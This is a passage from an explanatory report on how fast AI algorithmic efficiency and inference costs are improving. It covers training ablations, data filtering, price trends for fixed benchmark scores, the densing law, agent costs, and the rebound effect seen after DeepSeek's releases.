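They then tested the prediction by training two models on a trillion tokens each. One was a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 0.85 billion per token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, training took 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the mixture of experts and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense model. The mixture of experts finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, but it needs more memory because the chips have to hold all 17.5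 billion parameters.

### Optimisers and low-precision arithmetic

The backward pass computes which way each parameter should move, and the optimiser sets how far. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses one step size for every parameter. Adam adapts the step to each parameter's recent gradients. Gundlach and colleagues found that well-tuned SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, a variant of Adam, to train a model of 3.6 million parameters.

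Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimated its saving at about twofold but gave no scale or measurement. Muon has worked in at least one large run. Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Scaling studies report that Muon hardly changes the exponent in the scaling law, so its saving should be about the same at every scale.

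Low-precision arithmetic is harder to assess because it saves time, not FLOP. An NVIDIA H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so switching can save at most about half the time on those calculations.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). But DeepSeek-V3 also uses a mixture of experts and a more efficient form of attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from precision.

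### Better data

OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's dataset of upvoted web pages, has about 9 billion tokens. Developers now start from scrapes of the whole web and use much more elaborate filters. Some train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's scores.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better models. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

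The two savings can't simply be multiplied. That would give 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The benchmarks also favour some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText.

Filtering seems to matter less as compute grows, the opposite of the pattern for transformers. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this for models trained on pairs of images and text. Keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best with little compute, but looser filters worked better with more, because strict filtering made the model repeat the same examples too many times.

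Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. At low compute, the raw text gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, given enough passes through the data. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models.

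In an unusual setup, Mohri and colleagues gave their models a fixed pool of text and almost unlimited compute. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the model had to train on them many times. For a real web scrape of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that leaving the data unfiltered becomes the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP, some 200 times what the largest data centre of November 2026 could do in 100 days. Filtering should remain useful for now, but measurements at 10^19 FLOP may exaggerate how much it helps frontier models.

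### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, which Gundlach and colleagues date to 2012–2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure how much worse the model performs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

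| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions inside the feed-forward network | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09-fold |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05-fold |

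Even these modest figures overstate the total gain. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to their 2017 versions. Multiplying the components' separate savings together suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

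Together, all the tested changes, including the move from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 7.9. For innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers used figures from other studies: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four figures gives about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 to explain.

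The team then trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the advantage of the modern one stayed small. The LSTMs improved more slowly, and the gap widened as compute grew. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the frontier of 2023 in their data, the gain breaks down like this:

| Source of the gain | Compute saving |
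|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with OpenAI's 2020 balance of size and data | 352-fold |
| Switch to the Chinchilla balance | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, and a later revision lowered it to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The target is 6.5 times the revised figure. Better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

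### Why the saving grows with compute

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer, with C for training compute, are:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

Plotted on logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor of 1.9 falls along a straight line for each design, and the transformer's line is steeper. Here is the saving at two levels of compute:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss it reaches | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Saving |
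|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.37 | 6.2 × 10^15 | 6-fold |
| 10^21 | 2.86 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300-fold |

The transformer is the same in both rows. Each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the saving by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale.

The second row is a long extrapolation from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP, so small errors in the exponents grow large. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTMs may also not have had the best settings, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs.

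### The choice of reference

If savings grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the reference. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. The efficiency of its models appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers, if the saving over dense transformers is twofold at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

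Byrnes describes the first of those results as milking a one-time switch. He thinks this happened in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their formula attributes any such gain to the passage of time.

The problem is smaller when new methods are compared with recent ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, against their own recent methods. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the saving is about 3.3-fold. If the company tests the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, a saving of 2.5-fold. Only the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the extra compute.

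Over longer periods, compute growth makes a large difference to measured efficiency gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to calculate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the 21,400-fold gain depends on compute growth.

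Developers with little compute have therefore gained much less from better methods than you would expect from the headline figures. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would have given.

Mixtures of experts could further raise the share of the gains that depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold saving at every scale, whereas Tian and colleagues found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP, which grows with compute. Using seven instead of two would raise the total from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold, much closer to the target. But Tian and colleagues' design dates from 2025, so it isn't clear how much of that saving belongs in an account that stops in 2023.

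Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago reached a similar view from separate tests on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Together, three innovations that work at any size gave a 3.5-fold saving. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly saves time rather than FLOP, so 3.5 is probably too high as a measure of training efficiency. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use and helps in large models, saved nothing in training at this size. Josephson estimates that advances that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure rests largely on a reading of the literature, because the team tested only one size of model.

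### What the scaling experiments leave out

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study that produced the 22,000-fold figure, has accepted much of this criticism. In an early 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he gives considerable weight to gains that depend on scale, but he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. He also points out that models improved a lot over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than savings that appear only as compute grows.

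Gundlach and colleagues' experiments could hardly have detected the effect of better data, because they measured loss on a fixed kind of text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that an older model such as Llama 2 probably learned more about obscure forum posts and internet spam than the newer Qwen3 did. This matters little, because developers have chosen their data to improve skills that people care about. Those choices improve benchmark scores much more than they improve loss on ordinary web text, which probably helps explain why the benchmark-based estimates in the previous section are higher than the loss-based one.

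Another objection is that the ablations missed most of the field's ideas. The commenter who estimated Muon's saving also listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including multi-token prediction, new ways of routing tokens to experts, and rewriting training text with a language model. One of the paper's researchers replied that these fell outside its scope, which ends in 2023. That is a fair defence of the paper, but we can't tell from its results whether recent gains also depend on scale.

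Byrnes credits the transformer with a huge gain, and all later improvements to the learning algorithm with perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats innovations that allow longer passages separately because he doesn't know how to quantify them. Software optimisations can save a lot of time, but only up to a limit, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. Much of this work only keeps utilisation steady as clusters grow. Published figures support him. Large training runs reached 46% of peak speed in 2022 and around 40% in 2024 and 2025, with one at 55%.

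As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He suggests this breakdown:

- 8-fold from better data
- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from software optimisations

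Only the first and third of these reduce the FLOP needed. Together they cut it 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 1.57. The individual numbers are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But two quite different approaches both led to estimates of small-scale progress well below the threefold or tenfold a year that researchers estimate for large models, and in both, data accounts for the largest share of the progress.

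### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is the best evidence that methods can still improve quickly at a fixed, small scale. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as they can. The starting point in May 2024 was the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year.

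The gain in the contest did not depend on using more compute. Even at full speed with 16-bit numbers, eight H100s can do only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 1.43 minutes. The gain also did not come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because the starting model was already a transformer.

But the contest measures time, and some of the time saved comes from using the chips more efficiently. One record cut the time by 30%, mainly by adopting a new software library for attention, and another came from upgrading PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the records by how original the ideas were. Tuning, upgrades and moderate adaptations of known techniques sped up training about 21-fold, while more original ideas added only about 1.5-fold. A frontier developer has probably done most of the tuning and upgrading already.

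The contestants also optimised for one loss, one dataset and one machine. A trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with 100 billion, or may make its training unstable. The list of records leaves out failed ideas, so it gives little sense of how much compute the search used.

Some of the work has carried over to larger models, though. A contestant introduced the Muon optimizer in the third record, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it to train models thousands of times larger.

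## How fast is the cost of running a model falling?

Developers train a model once but pay to run it every time somebody uses it, so efficiency gains in inference can matter as much as those in training. In 2024 and 2025, the price of a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, of which better methods account for a factor of about 3. Meanwhile, the cost of using the best available model rose, because newer models write much more text before they answer.

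The easiest figure to look up is the price per token. Providers quote it per million tokens and charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). Customers care more about the cost per completed task:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

A model priced at $2 per million tokens costs 4 cents per attempt if it uses 20,000 tokens, while a model priced at $10 per million costs 2 cents if it uses only 2,000. If the first model succeeds half the time, it costs an average of 8 cents per completed task, despite its lower token price.

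The cost of a given ability is the lowest cost at which any model on the market reaches a particular score. This measure is the closest equivalent to the training-efficiency figures in the earlier sections.

### How providers cut running costs

A model takes 2N FLOP to process each token, where N is the number of parameters it uses for that token. Training a smaller model for longer reduces N, as does a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most other techniques instead save time on the chip, where reading the parameters from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

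An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, fills 60 gigabytes, so one H100 needs 18 milliseconds to read all the parameters. Suppose the chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 16-bit numbers | 56 | $10 |
| One user, 8-bit numbers | 112 | $5 |
| 64 users at once, 8-bit numbers | 7,100 | $0.08 |

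The second row shows quantisation, which halves the reading time by halving the size of each number. The third row adds batching, where the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token for all 64 users. The extra arithmetic takes about 2 milliseconds, less than the 9 milliseconds of reading. Real systems do worse because they also have to read stored data about each user's text and don't always have 64 users waiting.

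Caching the results of processing earlier tokens saves computation, because the model doesn't have to process the whole passage again for each new token. Many providers also keep the cache between requests and charge less for text the model has already processed. Speculative decoding, which sped up Teoh's multi-token models, also saves chip time.

Chips have improved in ways that their arithmetic speed doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

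Some price falls involve no technical change. If running a model costs $1 per million tokens and the provider keeps 80% of the price as profit, the price is $5. If competition cuts the margin to 50%, the price falls to $2. The investment firm a16z listed such competition among the causes of falling prices in 2024, because any provider can host an open-weight model (one anybody can download) and undercut the others. Margins can also rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which should let providers charge more.

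### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI measured prices across six benchmarks in 2025. For each one, it took a score that had been a record when a model first reached it. It then went through later models in order of release and kept those that scored at least as well at a lower price than any before. These are the models for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

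| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

(Prices are an average of input and output prices, with input counting three times as much.)

Fitting a line to the logarithms of these prices gives a 40-fold decline per year, while comparing only the first and last models gives about 27-fold. The decline was uneven, with the price falling almost 290-fold in the first 14 months and only 8% in the next seven.

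Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest declines began after January 2024, and excluding earlier data raised the median to 200-fold. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their long outputs make a price per token misleading. It also did not try to separate the effect of better methods from that of cheaper chips or lower profit margins.

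Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did try to separate them. (Gundlach also led the experiments on LSTMs and transformers in the previous section.) They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this formula:

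log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × (log-odds of the score) + b × time

The coefficient b measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score. The main results cover only models that had a better score or a lower cost than any earlier model.

To remove the effect of competition, the researchers repeated the analysis with open-weight models alone, on the grounds that competing hosts leave little room for profit. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year. Their figures break down like this:

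| Yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Ratio of the two, a rough guide to shrinking margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| What remains for better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The last row includes everything from better training data to distillation and batching. Its values don't depend much on the hardware estimate. Using Epoch AI's more recent figure for chips, 1.49-fold a year, would lower the GPQA result only to about 3.1.

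The price trend itself is a bigger source of uncertainty. The 90% interval for the GPQA figure of 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that were the best value when they appeared, the fall in price on GPQA disappeared after they adjusted for hardware. So customers who choose the best-value models get these savings, but the typical open-weight model didn't become cheaper for its ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the main analysis had only 13 data points, and the interval is wide enough to include rising prices.

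These rates are much lower than Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because they counted tokens per task, used more models and looked at a later period. The GPT-4 example supports the last reason, since the price had already fallen 75-fold by the time their data begin.

The cost also falls faster at higher levels of ability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's median of 50-fold is best compared with the 31-fold figure, because Epoch AI tracked scores that had recently been records. An ability gets cheaper fastest soon after a model first reaches it, when developers have had little time to optimise.

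Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) now estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It calls the 2025 study less than ideal evidence because the study leaves out reasoning models and because developers may have trained for its benchmarks. Tadepalli considers inference efficiency the ideal measure of efficiency progress for modelling AI research, and gives the 3.2-fold figure half the weight in a pooled estimate.

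Prices per token have fallen much more slowly than prices for a fixed level of ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. The decline was slower for economy models, whose price halved every 1.10 years (1.9-fold a year), and for mid-tier models, whose price halved every 1.55 years (1.6-fold a year). These figures don't account for how much better the models in each tier became over time.

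### The densing law

Another way to exclude chips and margins is to ignore prices altogether. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability a model has for its size:

capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 7 billion parameters matches a reference model with 14 billion, its density is 2.

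The researchers trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve that predicts the benchmark score from that loss. By running both curves backwards, they convert any model's score into an effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score if it were trained on a trillion tokens.

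Among 29 open models, the highest density (capability per parameter) doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version of that analysis covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, where the doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls 11-fold a year, and so does the number of FLOP per token.

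But density takes into account the size of the finished model, not the compute used to train it. The first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

Xiao and colleagues compared small models with the larger ones they were pruned or distilled from. Surprisingly, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspect that developers hadn't trained the others for long enough after shrinking them.

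They also illustrate the law with the price of models at the level of GPT-3.5, which fell 267-fold, from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 for Gemini 1.5 Flash in August 2024. The lower price seems to be for input tokens only. Epoch AI's averaged price for Gemini 1.5 Flash is $0.13, which makes the fall about 150-fold.

The densing law also depends on what the benchmarks test. Xiao and colleagues used tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, and acknowledged that some developers optimise for such tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released up to June 2026. If density had doubled every 3.5 months on this test, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. The paper concludes that this falsifies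 the densing law, but a result on one test can't disprove a trend measured on others. A more cautious conclusion is that small models have become much better at reasoning, while storing facts takes about as many parameters as before.

### When the best answer gets more expensive

The number of tokens used per task can rise or fall substantially. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems. The table combines Epoch AI's token counts with OpenAI's list prices.

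| | o4-mini, high effort (April 2025) | GPT-5.2, low effort (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for the benchmark | 43 million | 5 million |
| Price per million output tokens | $4.40 | $14.00 |
| Cost of output | $189 | $70 |

The price per token more than tripled, but the newer model needed far fewer tokens, so the cost of reaching the same score fell 2.7-fold in eight months, or about 4.4-fold a year. Developers can train models directly to use fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

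A customer who wants the best available score usually runs a newer model at high effort. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The cost of the best score can rise even while inference gets cheaper. If a given amount of inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best answer costs 10 times as much.

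The most efficient models now need far less hardware to run than the best ones. One estimate, from a report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

Agents have pushed token counts up further. A Stanford study from April, described in Quartz (2026), found that agentic coding tasks take 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or reasoning about code. Costs rise by a smaller factor because an agent mostly rereads text it has already processed, such as the files it is working on and the results of its earlier steps. This text can be cached, and cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as other input.

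For example, suppose GPT-5.2 answers one question in a chat and then carries out a coding task with 1,000 times as many tokens. At its launch prices, which were $1.75 per million input tokens, $0.175 for cached input and $14 for output, the costs might look like this:

| | Chat answer | Agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 900,000 |
| New input tokens | 500 | 80,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 20,000 |
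| Cost | $0.008 | $0.58 |

The cost rises about 70-fold, not 1,000-fold. If the price of a fixed level of ability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, then in two to three years the coding task will cost what the chat answer costs now. By then, customers may be giving agents much longer tasks.

Epoch AI says such a rapid fall in cost might not last, because models below a certain size may never make good agents, however developers train them. It adds that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the measured fall may overstate the true one.

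### How much recent progress came from spending more?

If models have improved mainly by using more tokens, further progress could become unaffordable. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the improvement from an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from using more tokens. Developers can set Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason for longer or shorter times. Ord assumed that it was the older model with added reinforcement learning.

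For each benchmark, Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths. The line shows what the newer model would have scored with as few tokens as the older one. Any improvement over the older model at that length comes from better training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
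|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer outputs used up to 30 times as many tokens. This is good evidence about the first reasoning models, but it covers only one pair of models, and the older model couldn't have used the extra tokens well without the training.

Gundlach and colleagues looked at many more models and found smaller shares. Among the best-value models, holding the cost of the benchmark fixed roughly halved the rate of progress on GPQA, but reduced it by only about 15–20% on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. In one comparison, $0.10 bought about the same AIME score as $1.00 had three months earlier.

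The questions in those benchmarks have a fixed size, but agents also take on longer jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this makes raw spending a poor measure of inference scaling. A job that takes an engineer eight hours costs more than a one-hour job, whether a person or a model does it. Redwood therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same job.

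METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) used one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical, they ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. Ord also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's costs for some OpenAI models were only estimates, and perhaps too high.

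Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view, and a more detailed analysis on the same blog explains the difference. Ord divided the spending limit a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. That limit has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, so it is much higher than the cost of a typical task. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10.

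On individual tasks, successful runs near each model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend across models. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, with the time horizon still doubling about every three months.

The Redwood Research analysis uses rough costs, because METR's data give only total tokens for most models, and the tasks that agents complete may be cheaper than others of the same length. But these problems could hide a rising trend only if they grew from one model to the next. The analysis is therefore better evidence about agents than Ord's reading of the chart, and it doesn't contradict Ord's earlier finding about the first reasoning models. If agents cost about 3% as much as people, developers could increase spending per task about thirtyfold before agents cost as much as people.

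## Do efficiency gains reduce the total demand for computing power?

Efficiency gains have not reduced the total demand for computing power so far. Each task needs less compute than it used to, but customers and developers have found so many more uses for compute that the total keeps rising. Anthropic's computing bill, for example, rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This trend could change, because it depends on how people respond to lower costs.

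### The rebound effect

When efficiency gains make a service cheaper, people usually use more of it, which cancels some of the resource saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Sometimes the extra use outweighs the saving, and total consumption of the resource rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

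The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is ε and the price falls by a factor of g, use rises by a factor of g^ε. Suppose that a new method cuts the compute needed for an answer to a fifth, and the price falls by the same factor:

| Elasticity | Number of answers (before = 1) | Total compute (before = 1) |
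|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

Total compute rises only if the elasticity is above 1, meaning that use grows more than in proportion to the fall in cost.

In practice, prices also fall because chips get cheaper and profit margins shrink, neither of which reduces the FLOP needed for an answer. Total compute can therefore grow even when total spending shrinks. On GPQA, for instance, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year. Better methods accounted for a 3.2-fold fall. With an elasticity of 0.8, use would rise 3.8-fold, so customers would spend 28% less but use 19% more FLOP.

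It's hard to measure the elasticity of demand for AI, because models get better while they get cheaper, and customers respond to both. Other markets offer little guidance, because efficiency gains have had different effects in different markets. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* points out that most studies of energy find a rebound too small to raise total consumption. More efficient cars, for example, mainly save their owners money, but more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

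The elasticity can also change as a market matures. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US economic output in 2000, then declined as a share of output. One plausible reason is that people already had most of the computers they wanted, since a second phone adds little to the first even if it is cheap.

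Training works differently, because a developer is choosing the size of one large run and not buying millions of answers. Suppose that a new method makes every FLOP of training ten times as effective. The most profitable response depends on what a better model is worth:

| Value of a better model to the developer | Best size of the training run afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed level of ability | A tenth as large |
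| The same extra amount for every tenfold rise in effective compute | Unchanged |
| Proportional to the square root of effective compute | Ten times as large |

In the second case, doubling the run brings the same extra income as before at the same extra cost, so the developer has no reason to change the run's size. In the third, the new method makes a run of any size worth about three times as much, so the developer profits by expanding the run until the extra income from more compute no longer covers its cost. A developer competing to have the best model is probably closer to the third case than the first, as long as investors will pay for the chips.

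### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 investors briefly bet that efficiency gains would reduce demand for computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024, and on 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 was close to OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks, and anyone could download it.

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Later in 2025, it estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost an additional $294,000.

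These figures cover only the final training. DeepSeek's report on V3 said that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excluded salaries. The omission is probably large, because AI developers use most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper found that this is also true of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders.

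Still, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and its final training run used about a tenth as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

On 27 January, NVIDIA's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company on the US stock market until then. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if they could train good models with so little compute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox in response.

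Chip purchases kept rising. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash to $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. By June 2026, Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Sales of AI chips, measured by total computing power, were still growing fast in late 2026.

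Companies order chips and plan data centres well in advance, so some of this spending would have happened anyway, and the increase doesn't prove that DeepSeek's methods raised demand. But nearly two years later, the fall in demand that investors feared hasn't happened.

### Does efficiency cause the spending?

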